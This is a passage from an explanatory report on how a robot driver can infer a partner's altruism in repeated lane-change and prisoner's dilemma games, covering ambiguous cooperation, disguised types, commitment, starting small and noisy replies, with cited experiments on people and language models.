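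If the details of the car's path matter, a scenario tree is probably the better choice, provided R gives a realistic value to the rounds beyond the end of the tree. An information bonus is easier to set up, but in Hu and Fisac's simulations it took just as long to compute and performed worse. For a long series of noisy encounters with the same partner, Fisher information is a simple way to decide how strongly to test, as long as R doesn't phase out testing before it has enough evidence.

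The harm a bad test could do matters as much as the number of rounds. In the nudging example, R loses 0.5 points in total from 25 nudges of size 0.2, the same as from one full nudge, and learns just as much. Small nudges are therefore better if a large one might cause a crash, because R can stop as soon as C fails to respond. But if R will meet C only once or twice more, it doesn't have time for 25 nudges.

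R should also set a firm limit on the risk of a collision instead of relying on a penalty for collisions. With only a penalty, a large enough weight on information could make a dangerous test look worthwhile. Hu and Fisac describe two ways to set such a limit: a separate safety system that overrides the planner, or a maximum probability of collision. Their own simulations used only a penalty, which doesn't guarantee safety.

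When every test is dangerous, R may be able to learn about C before they interact. In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025) model a player that divides a limited budget among sensors before the game begins. The other player knows the allocation and what the sensors reveal, and adjusts its play accordingly, so R has to solve the game again for each allocation it considers. Their algorithm does this repeatedly, each time shifting the budget slightly to lower the player's expected loss, until no small change improves the allocation.

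## Telling altruism apart from self-interested cooperation

The planning methods so far assume that C chooses whatever suits it best in the current round. If C looks ahead, it may instead give way because it expects something in return, so a selfish partner can make exactly the same moves as an altruist. This is an identification problem, because several explanations predict the same data and more of that data can't separate them.

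### Why cooperation is weak evidence

The original lane-change game avoids this problem because R has nothing to offer C. Now suppose that R can repay C by letting C in at the next junction, and does so only if C gave way. C then gains 6 points and R loses 1.

A selfish C that gives way to a merge loses 5 points now and gains 6 in the next round, so it gives way if its discount factor δ is at least 5/6. A C that also cares about R gives way if

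(1 − α)(6δ − 5) + α(13 − δ) ≥ 0

which rearranges to α ≥ (5 − 6δ)/(18 − 7δ).

| C's discount factor | Smallest α at which C gives way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 5/6 or more | 0 |

When C gives way, R therefore learns about a combination of α and δ. Suppose R thinks C is equally likely to be an altruist, a patient egoist (a selfish player with a high δ) or an impatient egoist. If C gives way once, R can rule out the impatient egoist, and the other two possibilities rise to 50% each. They stay at 50% even if C gives way a hundred times.

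R needs to know whether C is an altruist or an egoist only if it wants to stop repaying C. R saves 1 point each time it doesn't repay an altruist. But if C is an egoist and realises that R won't return the favour, C will stay ahead, and R will get −10 instead of 3 the next time it merges.

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish C also cooperates if it is patient and confident enough that R will cooperate. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study two selfish players who don't know how patient the other is. Each player either uses a grim trigger or always defects. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate, and must believe the other will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 50% at δ = 0.5 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. A refusal is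 therefore ambiguous too, because C may be impatient or may doubt that R will cooperate.

C might also be a reciprocator, who helps R only because R has treated it well. Or C might give way out of habit, without considering anybody's payoffs.

### What people's cooperation reveals

*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) measured altruism separately and checked whether it predicted cooperation. It used data from 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. Each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed by the computer, so a defection could be an accident.

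When the benefit was 3 units, the only equilibrium was to defect every time. With the larger benefits, even selfish players could cooperate in equilibrium.

After these games, most subjects played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger whom the researchers would recruit later. The stranger couldn't repay them. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

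Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, people who gave money to the stranger cooperated more, by an estimated 16 percentage points (p = 0.045). In the other sessions, the estimated difference was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect throughout those sessions (p = 0.059).

The thresholds for α help explain this. In a single round, a player needs an α of at least 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 to cooperate when the benefit is 3, but only 0.2 when it is 8. Altruists should therefore find it easier to cooperate at the higher benefit. But selfish players also have a reason to cooperate there, so cooperation no longer distinguishes altruists from selfish players.

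Defection wasn't good evidence of selfishness either. In games where cooperation was profitable, 14% to 23% of subjects still always defected, although this earned them less than most cooperative strategies. Dreber and colleagues suspect that these people had never learned how willing others were to cooperate.

The subjects' own accounts also point to self-interest. Between 75% and 83% of them rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the other player, depending on the session and the previous round's outcome.

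The contrast between the sessions is limited evidence, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender. One $6 choice is also a rough measure of altruism. Stanley and colleagues point out that when the total is fixed, giving money away also narrows the gap between the two people, so a gift may reflect a dislike of being ahead. Still, the result matches what theory predicts, and it suggests that R should pay most attention to cooperation that self-interest can't explain.

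In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) look for motives in how people's behaviour changes over time. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally.

They first grouped people whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each person has a cooperative or a defecting intention and can switch between the two from round to round. The model estimates the rewards that would make people's choices sensible.

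Their ten-round games produced six groups. The right-hand column shows which of the explanations above could account for each.

| Pattern of contributions | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing throughout | Impatience, or doubt about the others |
| Frequent switches between high and low | None of them fits well |
| Almost everything, then a sudden and lasting stop | Reciprocity, or a selfish grim trigger |
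| High at first, then falling, with full defection near the end | Patient self-interest |
| High throughout, even when others contribute little | Altruism or habit |
| High throughout, while others also contribute | Any of them |

Hausladen and colleagues compare the fourth group to farsighted free-riders who "feed the cow" before milking it. Such a player looks generous in the early rounds. Only the people who kept contributing when others didn't are hard to explain by self-interest.

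The frequent switchers made up 21.4% of all participants. Their share fell from 41% in seven-round games to zero in thirty-round games, perhaps because people settle on a strategy when they have more time. R shouldn't conclude much from one refusal by a partner who switches often.

These groups are only approximate. They account for about 30% of the variation in people's histories, and 27% of participants were closer to another group than to their own. The model's "intentions" describe whether someone is currently inclined to cooperate, which can be true of a patient egoist in the middle of a game as well as of an altruist.

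### Tests that separate the explanations

R needs situations in which the explanations predict different replies. C could be an altruist with α = 0.5, a patient egoist with α = 0 and δ = 0.9, or a reciprocator, who acts like the altruist while R treats it well and otherwise like an egoist who ignores the future. R merges ahead in every test. It repays C afterwards unless the table shows otherwise.

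| Test | Altruist | Patient egoist | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| R can't repay C | Gives way | Stays ahead | Gives way if R has treated it well |
| Both know this is their last meeting | Gives way | Stays ahead | Gives way if R has treated it well |
| The chance of meeting again halves | Gives way | Stays ahead | Gives way if R has treated it well |
| One point of the cost moves from R to C | Gives way | Stays ahead | Gives way unless it thinks R is being greedy |
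| R skips a favour it owes, then merges again | Gives way | Stays ahead | Stays ahead |

In the third test, the egoist's effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The favour is then worth only 2.7 points to the egoist today, less than the 5 it loses by giving way.

R might carry out the fourth test by merging a little closer, so that C has to brake harder. C would then lose 6 points by giving way, and a favour worth 6 in the next round can't make up for that at any discount factor below 1. This test can detect even slight altruism because the favour covers most of C's loss. At δ = 0.9, C gives way if α is at least 0.04. If C gives way, R would learn that C cares a little, but not that C would give way without a favour.

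The first four tests can't distinguish an altruist from a reciprocator that R has treated well, so R needs the fifth if it ever intends to treat C badly. R should leave that test until last, because it could turn a helpful partner into an unhelpful one.

A driver who gives way out of habit looks like an altruist in every row of the table. To check for this, R can try to merge without a favour in a place where it could easily back out. If R would lose nothing from a refusal, an altruistic C needs an α of at least 5/8 to give way. The altruist in the table should therefore stay ahead, while the habitual driver will still give way.

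These tests lead to a large loss if C refuses to let R merge. A nudge leads to a smaller one, but without the prospect of a favour it would fail to detect altruists with α below 1/2.

The last-meeting test can give good evidence of altruism, but it comes too late for R to use with that partner. It is more useful for learning about a population. Dreber and colleagues cite two experiments, by Cabral and colleagues and by Reuben and Suetens, that varied whether players knew a round was the last. Both teams concluded that most players were selfish.

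R also has to observe a choice that C doesn't expect R to reward. If C knows that R is watching and will remember, C may give way in the hope of later favours, even if it is an egoist. R could instead watch how C treats a stranger C is unlikely to meet again, though C could still mislead R by disguising its type.

Instead of sorting C into one of these types, R could jointly estimate how altruistic C is and how much C discounts the future. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes a player with separate parameters for altruism (α) and for discounting the future (δ). To estimate both, R needs data from rounds in which C's chance of being repaid differed. If that chance were always the same, many pairs of α and δ would fit the data equally well.

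### Choosing a prior for people

When the evidence is this ambiguous, R's conclusions depend heavily on its prior, or starting belief. Stanley and colleagues' work is useful here because they measured both what people value and what people expect others to value.

In one model, an observer starts with a distribution over another person's self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. In a test of the model, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer players with fixed preferences. The model fitted these predictions much better than any of more than 15,000 alternatives in which observers sort others into a few types. People seem to think of altruism as a matter of degree. This supports giving R a continuous prior when its partner is a person, though it doesn't prove that people's way of learning is the best one.

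In the simulations, the observer's estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values after 24 choices. The payoffs varied at random, so the choices exposed different trade-offs. R would learn more slowly if it offered C the same trade-off every time.

A revised version of their analysis suggests that people are less altruistic than the average α of 1/4 used so far. That average still holds for the 30 participants who put positive weight on both players' payoffs. But across all 73 participants, the average weight was 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's, which corresponds to an α of about 0.06. A third put negative weight on the other person's payoff, compared with 27% in the earlier version.

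Suppose the two weights are independent and normally distributed, with the averages and spreads that Stanley and colleagues report. If we ignore envy and guilt, about 24% of people would give way to a merge in the original lane-change game, and 8% would give way to a test. R should then merge behind if it expects ten or fewer later rounds, test if it expects 11 to 19, and merge ahead if it expects 20 or more. Under a uniform belief, only three later rounds were needed to justify merging ahead.

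The participants overestimated how altruistic others were. On average, they expected others to weight their own payoff at 0.46 and the other person's at 0.15, or an α of about 1/4. An R that relied on people's intuitions would also overestimate strangers' altruism.

Even the lower estimate may be too high, because participants knew how likely they were to meet again. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made participants more cooperative, even though they couldn't repay each other within a round. The difficulty of telling altruism from self-interest therefore also affects the data R would use for its prior. Drivers could also easily differ from these undergraduates.

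A distribution over a fixed α also leaves out reciprocity. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of public goods experiments in which 61% of people were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others contribute, and 19% contributed nothing. R should therefore give substantial weight to the possibility that C is a reciprocator.

It also matters whether R is a person or a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either another person or GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. When players could chat before every round, about 40% of those facing another person played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. Almost nobody played tit-for-tat against GPT-5.2. The most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was unconditional cooperation, which 40% of people used,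 compared with 15% against a person. These strategies are hard to tell apart because cooperation rarely broke down, but a prior based on how people treat each other may not suit an artificial R.

### Language models as partners

If C is a language model, R has even less reason to use a prior measured in people. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every version of Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, while people did so in 50% to 65% of games in the versions without chat. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and its play most closely resembled tit-for-tat.

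Cooperation in this game could come from altruism, reciprocity or patient self-interest. With the payoffs in this game, a selfish player needs a discount factor of only 0.35 to cooperate, and the chance of another round was 0.8.

Researchers can easily misjudge what self-interest predicts. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the paper described the game as having a known maximum length, which would mean selfish players should defect from the start. But the models had received no information about the length, and the revised paper acknowledges that cooperation could be an equilibrium in the game they played.

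Changing the probability that the game continues should help to separate the explanations, but many language models don't adjust their cooperation in response. *CoopEval* (2026) finds this in repeated games, and Anwar and Georgalos cite similar results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the earlier table, a partner that keeps cooperating when the future matters less is an altruist or a well-treated reciprocator. A language model might do the same because it learned in training to cooperate in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

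Some of GPT-5.2's behaviour in other games fits that explanation. In *CoopEval*, the model often defected in the first round of a public goods game and of the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other. Defecting so early is hard to reconcile with a stable concern for the other player.

Some artificial partners do respond to the prospect of future rounds. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger and colleagues in which simple Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, responded to both the chance that the game would continue and the reward for cooperating.

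Language models also respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as the scale of the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) collected 200,000 decisions from five models, each playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with all the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling doesn't change the α at which a player should cooperate, which is 0.2 against a cooperator and 0.4 against a defector.

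| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

If R estimated Grok's altruism from games with tiny payoffs, it would expect mostly defection in games with ordinary payoffs, but Grok mostly cooperated in those. How strongly the models reacted to the stakes also depended on the language of the prompt, typically differing by a factor of about two between the most and least sensitive languages. Language may not be the only cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

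Unexpectedly, all five models cooperated more at the two smallest scales when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, and Qwen and Grok also did so at the larger scales. In contrast, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that three older models contributed at most about 2% of the time when told to be selfish in a public goods game. R therefore can't safely use a description of a language model's character to predict how it will behave.

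A dictator game removes the hope of repayment, but it doesn't solve this problem. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gives language models dictator games designed for people and notes that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect their decisions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs across providers and model generations. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their results don't reliably predict how the strongest current models behave.

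A prior based on human data describes how altruism varies between people and assumes that each person's α is fairly stable. With a language model, much of the variation comes from the prompt, the stakes and the language. Two copies of the same model with the same prompt may behave almost identically, so R can learn about one by testing the other. But updating the model or changing the prompt can make those results useless.

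R should therefore start with a broad prior for each combination of model and prompt, and narrow it with results from the same game, at the same stakes and in the same language. Before treating the model's cooperation as altruism, R should also vary the chance of repayment and how much C gives up by cooperating. If the model's replies don't change with any of these, R may still be able to predict them, but it shouldn't use them to estimate α.

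## Allowing for a partner that disguises its type

Unlike a patient egoist that returns favours, some partners choose their replies to influence what R concludes about them. The basic method doesn't allow for this because it assumes that C ignores the future. A C that knows R is learning and cares about later rounds may imitate another type. For example, a fairly generous C can gain by looking selfish in the lane-change game, and a selfish C can gain by looking cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma.

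### Pretending to be selfish

Suppose C has α = 0.4 and R merges ahead in the first round. C's effective payoff is 0 if it gives way and −2.2 if it refuses, so a C that ignores the future gives way. If C gives way, R will merge ahead in every later round, and C will get 0 each time. If C refuses, R will merge behind from then on, and C will get 2.2 each time. With *n* later rounds, C's total is 0 if it gives way and 2.2*n* − 2.2 if it refuses. C therefore does better by feigning selfishness if there are two or more later rounds, or if the rounds go on forever and its discount factor is above 1/2.

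Geary and colleagues don't study a partner that disguises its type, but their payoffs let us work out which types would do so. By refusing a merge, C loses 18α − 5 in the current round. It gains 5 − 7α in each later round in which R merges behind instead of ahead. Every type with α between 5/18 and 5/7 therefore gains if R settles on merging behind, but more generous types take longer to recover what they lost by refusing.

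| C's α | Later rounds needed for pretence to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 77 |
| 5/7 or more | Never pays |

This makes R's prospects much worse. With a uniform belief and nine later rounds, 72% of short-sighted partners would give way to a first merge, but only 38% of farsighted ones would, because C now needs an α of at least 0.62. The next table shows R's net gain from testing or merging ahead in the first round, compared with always merging behind. It assumes that R takes C's first reply as final. (R has no reason to try again after a farsighted C refuses, because the chance of success stays too low in every later round. After a short-sighted C refuses a test, merging ahead would be worthwhile with nine rounds left, but R does better still by merging ahead from the start.)

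| Later rounds | Testing a short-sighted C | Testing a farsighted C | Merging ahead of a short-sighted C | Merging ahead of a farsighted C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.28 | −1.97 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.72 | −1.74 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 4.39 | 11.39 | 0.86 |

If C is farsighted, R does better by testing than by merging ahead, no matter how many rounds follow, which isn't true if C is short-sighted. More partners will refuse a test than a merge, because refusing a test harms R less and so bothers a generous C less. But R also loses far less when a test is refused than when a merge is.

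People often look ahead in this way. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2005) analyses 28 experimental sessions in which a long-run player faced a series of short-run players who didn't know its type. It estimates that most long-run players anticipated how the others would learn and "taught" them accordingly.

### Pretending to be cooperative

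Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) give the classic account of the opposite pretence in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They wanted to explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Two selfish players who know each other's payoffs should defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Kreps and colleagues add the assumption that R assigns a small probability *q* to C being able to play only tit-for-tat.

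The argument is easiest to follow with the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. If we subtract the 2 points each player gets from mutual defection, mutual cooperation is worth 1, defecting on a cooperator is worth 2, and cooperating with a defector is worth −2.

1. If C ever makes a move that tit-for-tat wouldn't, R knows that C is selfish. Both then defect until the end, which is worth 0.
2. If R defects, a selfish C defects in the next round. Tit-for-tat would do the same, so C can follow its immediate interest without giving itself away.
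3. R can always cooperate until C defects, and then defect for good. With *n* rounds left, this earns *n* points against tit-for-tat and loses at most 2 against a selfish C, so R can expect at least *qn* − 2. If R has just defected, it has to accept one retaliation first, and can expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) − 4.
4. By playing tit-for-tat, a selfish C can keep its total within 4 points of R's. It can therefore expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) − 8.
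5. If C drops the disguise, it gets at most 2 points and then nothing. If it keeps the disguise, it loses at most 2 points now and can expect at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 8 from the remaining rounds. Keeping the disguise is better whenever *n* is above 2 + 12/*q*.

If *q* is 10%, C imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 122 rounds remain, whether the game has 200 rounds or 2,000. R learns nothing about C's type during those rounds, so after 1,878 rounds of a 2,000-round game, it still thinks there is a 10% chance that C is tit-for-tat. R also cooperates until near the end, at least if the players avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both.

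C may well keep up the disguise longer than this, because the bound is loose. In one of Kreps and colleagues' examples, R is certain that it faces tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the bound allows defection in the last ten.

R doesn't even have to be fooled by the disguise. Suppose R knows C is selfish, but C isn't sure that R knows. C then plays tit-for-tat, hoping R is fooled, and R acts as if it is fooled because it profits from C's cooperation.

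But it matters which type C imitates. Tit-for-tat is a rule of behaviour, while α describes how C values the outcome of each round. Kreps and colleagues point out that if both players know R is selfish, and R is unsure only about C's payoffs in each round, then R and a selfish C defect throughout. R will defect in the last round whatever it believes about α, so C gains nothing by looking generous in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but they can also defect throughout.

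A selfish C does have a reason to imitate an altruist if R moves first and C replies, because R's best move then depends on α. Suppose they play this version for two rounds. R thinks there is a 70% chance that C has α = 0.3, which would lead it to return R's cooperation, and a 30% chance that C is selfish. A selfish C that defects immediately gets 4 points and then 2. If it returns R's cooperation in the first round and defects in the second, it gets 3 and then 4, so it pretends to be an altruist. R learns nothing from the first round, but still cooperates in the second, because a 70% chance of 3 points is better than a certain 2.

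### Testing the reputation account

Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' explanation by varying how likely people were to face a real tit-for-tat player. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the four treatments, each with 200 choices per person, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| Treatment | Games | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 20 games of 10 rounds | One person for each game |
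| Computer50 | 20 games of 10 rounds | 50% chance of a computer playing tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | 20 games of 10 rounds | 0.1% chance of a computer playing tit-for-tat |
| Strangers | 200 single rounds | A new person every round |

People cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. The other two treatments were in between and didn't differ significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of people in each treatment except Strangers cooperated in the first round of a game. The rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round, as it would if many of them were pretending. In Strangers, the rate was below 30% in the last ten rounds.

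With experience, people in Partners and Computer50 also kept cooperating for longer. The average round of the first defection rose from below 2 in the first game to above 5 in the last. But in an earlier experiment by Selten and Stoecker, subjects' intended first defection moved earlier, from round 9.2 in the 13th game to round 7.4 in the 25th.

Other experiments reviewed by Embrey and colleagues suggest that reputation is only part of the explanation. Cox and colleagues studied a version in which one player moves first, and showed the first movers how the second movers had behaved in an earlier experiment. If people cooperate because they are unsure of their partner's type, this information should have reduced cooperation, but cooperation rose. Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40% of them behaved as conditional cooperators who never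 defected first, even when this lost them a significant amount. R would be wrong to treat them all as egoists waiting until the last round to defect.

### How much R can lose

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader that learns a follower's type from its replies, and a follower that consistently behaves like another type. In the main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The ranger gets 1 point for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for area 2, and −1 for missing it. A type A poacher values a successful attack at 3 points in area 1 and 1/3 of a point in area 2, while type B values both at 1 point. Either type loses 1 point if caught.

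Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which earns the ranger 0.5 points on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger should divide its time equally, which earns both of them 0. If the two types are equally common and reply honestly, the ranger averages 0.25.

But type A does better by acting like type B. The ranger then divides its time equally, and type A attacks area 1, which earns type A an average of 1 point. The ranger's average falls to 0.

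*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can do more damage if it can imitate any payoffs. In a version of the paper's example, the leader gets 1 point if both players choose their first action and nothing otherwise. The follower gets 1 point if it chooses its first action and the leader chooses her second, nothing if both choose their first, and 0.1 points whenever it chooses its second.

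The leader can choose her first action up to 90% of the time and the follower will still choose its own first action. She then averages 0.9 points and the follower averages 0.1. If the follower behaves as if its second action were worth almost 1 point, the leader has to choose her second action almost every time to keep the follower on its first. The follower's average then rises to almost 1 point and the leader's falls to almost 0.

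Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, and no other outcome. The maximin payoff is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. They also give a fast method for finding the fake payoffs, so a complicated game doesn't protect the leader.

In the lane-change game, R can guarantee itself 0.5 points a round by merging behind three-quarters of the time and testing otherwise. A C that could imitate any payoffs could leave R with only that. But R knows everything about C's payoffs except α, so C can only imitate other values of α without giving itself away. If C's α is below 5/7, C most prefers that R merge behind, which still gives R 1 point. C's disguise then deprives R of the extra 2 points from merging ahead, and R also loses any points given up in failed tests.

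### Committing to a policy in advance

Gan and colleagues show that the ranger can recover nearly all of its loss by announcing in advance how it will treat each type it identifies. It still patrols the areas almost equally against a poacher that acts like type B, but changes the patrol probabilities slightly so that this poacher attacks area 2 instead of area 1. This lowers the ranger's payoff against a real type B by 0.005 points, but type A gets so little from area 2 that it now does better by behaving honestly. The ranger averages 0.2475 points, almost as much as it would if poachers never lied.

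R can do something similar by promising not to take full advantage of what it learns. Suppose R will play ten rounds and thinks there is an 80% chance that C has α = 0.4 and a 20% chance that C is selfish. If C expects that giving way once will lead R to merge ahead in every remaining round, C will refuse the first merge. R could instead promise that, if C gives way, it will merge ahead only once more and then merge behind for the remaining eight rounds. C's total effective payoff is then 17.6 whether it gives way or refuses, and C breaks ties in R's favour, so it gives way. R expects 11 points, compared with 10 from always merging behind.

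R would earn more by breaking the promise once C has conceded, so C will believe R only if something commits R to keeping it, such as a fixed rule that R's designers publish.

R may also struggle to find the best policy. Gan and colleagues prove that with *k* types, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/*k* of the best possible payoff, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The problem is manageable when there are only a few types, so R could divide α into a few levels and solve for those. It is also manageable with many types if the leader can randomise between outcomes and considers only policies under which honesty is best for every type.

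These results assume that the follower imitates the same type throughout. Gan and colleagues leave open what the leader should do if the follower drops the disguise once the leader has finished learning.

### Making the disguise expensive

A test is more informative if a selfish partner has to give up a lot to pass it. In the two-round game where R moves first, a selfish C loses 1 point by returning R's cooperation in the first round and gains 2 points from R's trust in the second. If R triples the stakes of the first round, C would lose 3 points by pretending, so a selfish C defects immediately and R learns its type. But R then gets nothing in that round, when it could have had 6 points by defecting. If more rounds follow, C gains more from a good reputation, so R has to raise the stakes further.

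R has a harder time detecting a generous C that pretends to be selfish. Refusing a merge bothers a generous C because it harms R. To discourage false refusals more strongly, R has to risk greater harm to itself, which a C that really is selfish will inflict.

### Starting small

R can also begin with small stakes and raise them if C cooperates. In Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly choose the stakes of their relationship and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson studies an equilibrium in which they start small. A later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that in the most efficient equilibria the stakes generally grow, the types separate quickly, and good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. This quick separation doesn't occur in the outcome that the 1999 paper selects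 by requiring the partners' plan to survive renegotiation.

Small stakes limit R's losses, but they also let a selfish partner pretend to be altruistic while giving up little. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) measured both effects in *Building rational cooperation*. They had 110 students each play 20 two-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. If the stake in a round was *x*, mutual cooperation paid each player 3*x* and mutual defection paid each *x*. A player who defected on a cooperator got 4*x*, and the cooperator got nothing. The stakes of the two rounds always added up to 10, but the split varied.

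| Share of stakes in the second round | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the second round | Average points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned the most when the first round was somewhat smaller than the second, which had about 60% to 65% of the stakes. Making the first round very small didn't help. Pairs earned only about 25 points when all the stakes were in one round.

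The first round was a poor test of what a partner would do in the second. Both players cooperated in the first round of 232 games that had stakes in both rounds. They both cooperated again in only 26 of these, or 11%. Some players probably cooperated early to build a reputation they meant to exploit. Others may have been more generous when little was at stake, since people also cooperated more in second rounds with small stakes.

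In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) repeated the experiment but let players propose the split. The players moved toward putting about a third of the stakes in the first round, and earned more than players who had the same split imposed on them. The researchers suggest that a partner may learn something from seeing a player propose a sensible split. They also explain that the first stake shouldn't be too small, because if cooperating costs almost nothing, everyone will do it and a partner learns nothing about a player's type.

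Starting small is probably more reliable for learning about a partner's ability than about its altruism. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models companies that place a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can handle a large project. A supplier that lacks the ability can't gain it just because it wants the larger contract, whereas a selfish partner can easily be generous once.

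### Hiding the test

If C thinks R is merging for ordinary reasons and will forget C's reply, C has no reason to distort that reply. R could therefore limit its tests to places where it would plausibly want to change lanes anyway. But if C meets R repeatedly, it may notice that R merges ahead after C gives way and behind after C refuses. Once C works out this rule, R can no longer hide that it is learning.

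C may also resent a secret test. If C is a reciprocator and decides that R is spiteful, R could lose the cooperation it was testing for. If R will meet C many times, R is usually better off announcing a policy that C has no reason to game than relying on C not to notice the test.

### When the disguise doesn't matter

R can be better off with a pretender than with an honest egoist. In the two-round game with a 70% chance of α = 0.3, R expects 5.1 points if a selfish C pretends and 4.8 if it defects immediately, because the pretence gives R a cooperative first round. Similarly, in one of Gan and colleagues' examples, a follower in a prisoner's dilemma pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation. The leader therefore cooperates, and both players end up better off than if the follower had been honest.

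R doesn't have to know why C cooperates, as long as C will keep doing so for as long as R needs. But R does have to know roughly when C will no longer have a reason to pretend, so that R can keep the stakes low near the end or stop relying on C before the last round.

A disguise also does no harm if R would treat the real type and the imitated type the same. A C with α = 0.75 gains nothing by acting as if it had α = 0.9, because R merges ahead of both. In Gan and colleagues' randomly generated games, a leader that naively trusted a deceitful follower usually earned almost as much as it would have with an honest one. The loss grew with the number of possible types and was clearer when the types differed in how much their interests conflicted with the leader's.

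When C pretends to be selfish in the lane-change game, R loses 2 points in every later round. But their combined score is higher when R merges behind, so a designer who cares about both drivers may have little reason to expose the pretence.

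## Reading responses that are noisy or delayed

So far, R has seen C's replies accurately and immediately, whether or not they were honest. In practice, C may slow down because of a pothole, or decide to give way but take a second to brake. If R misreads a refused test as giving way, the interval update discards every α below 1/2, and no later reply can restore those values. R therefore needs a rule that makes a type less likely without ruling it out.

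### Replacing intervals with probabilities

Errors can come from either player. C can choose the wrong reply, or R can misread the right one.

The usual model of mistaken choices is the softmax rule, under which C picks better replies more often, but not always. With two replies,

P(C gives way) = 1/(1 + e^(−β × advantage))

The advantage is C's effective payoff from giving way minus its effective payoff from staying ahead. β measures how careful C is. At β = 0, C chooses at random, and as β grows, C approaches the perfect chooser assumed by the basic method. For the test, the advantage is 6α − 3. With β = 1, a C with α = 0.2 gives way to a test 14% of the time, and a C with α = 0.9 gives way 92% of the time. At the indifference point, α = 1/2, C gives way half the time.

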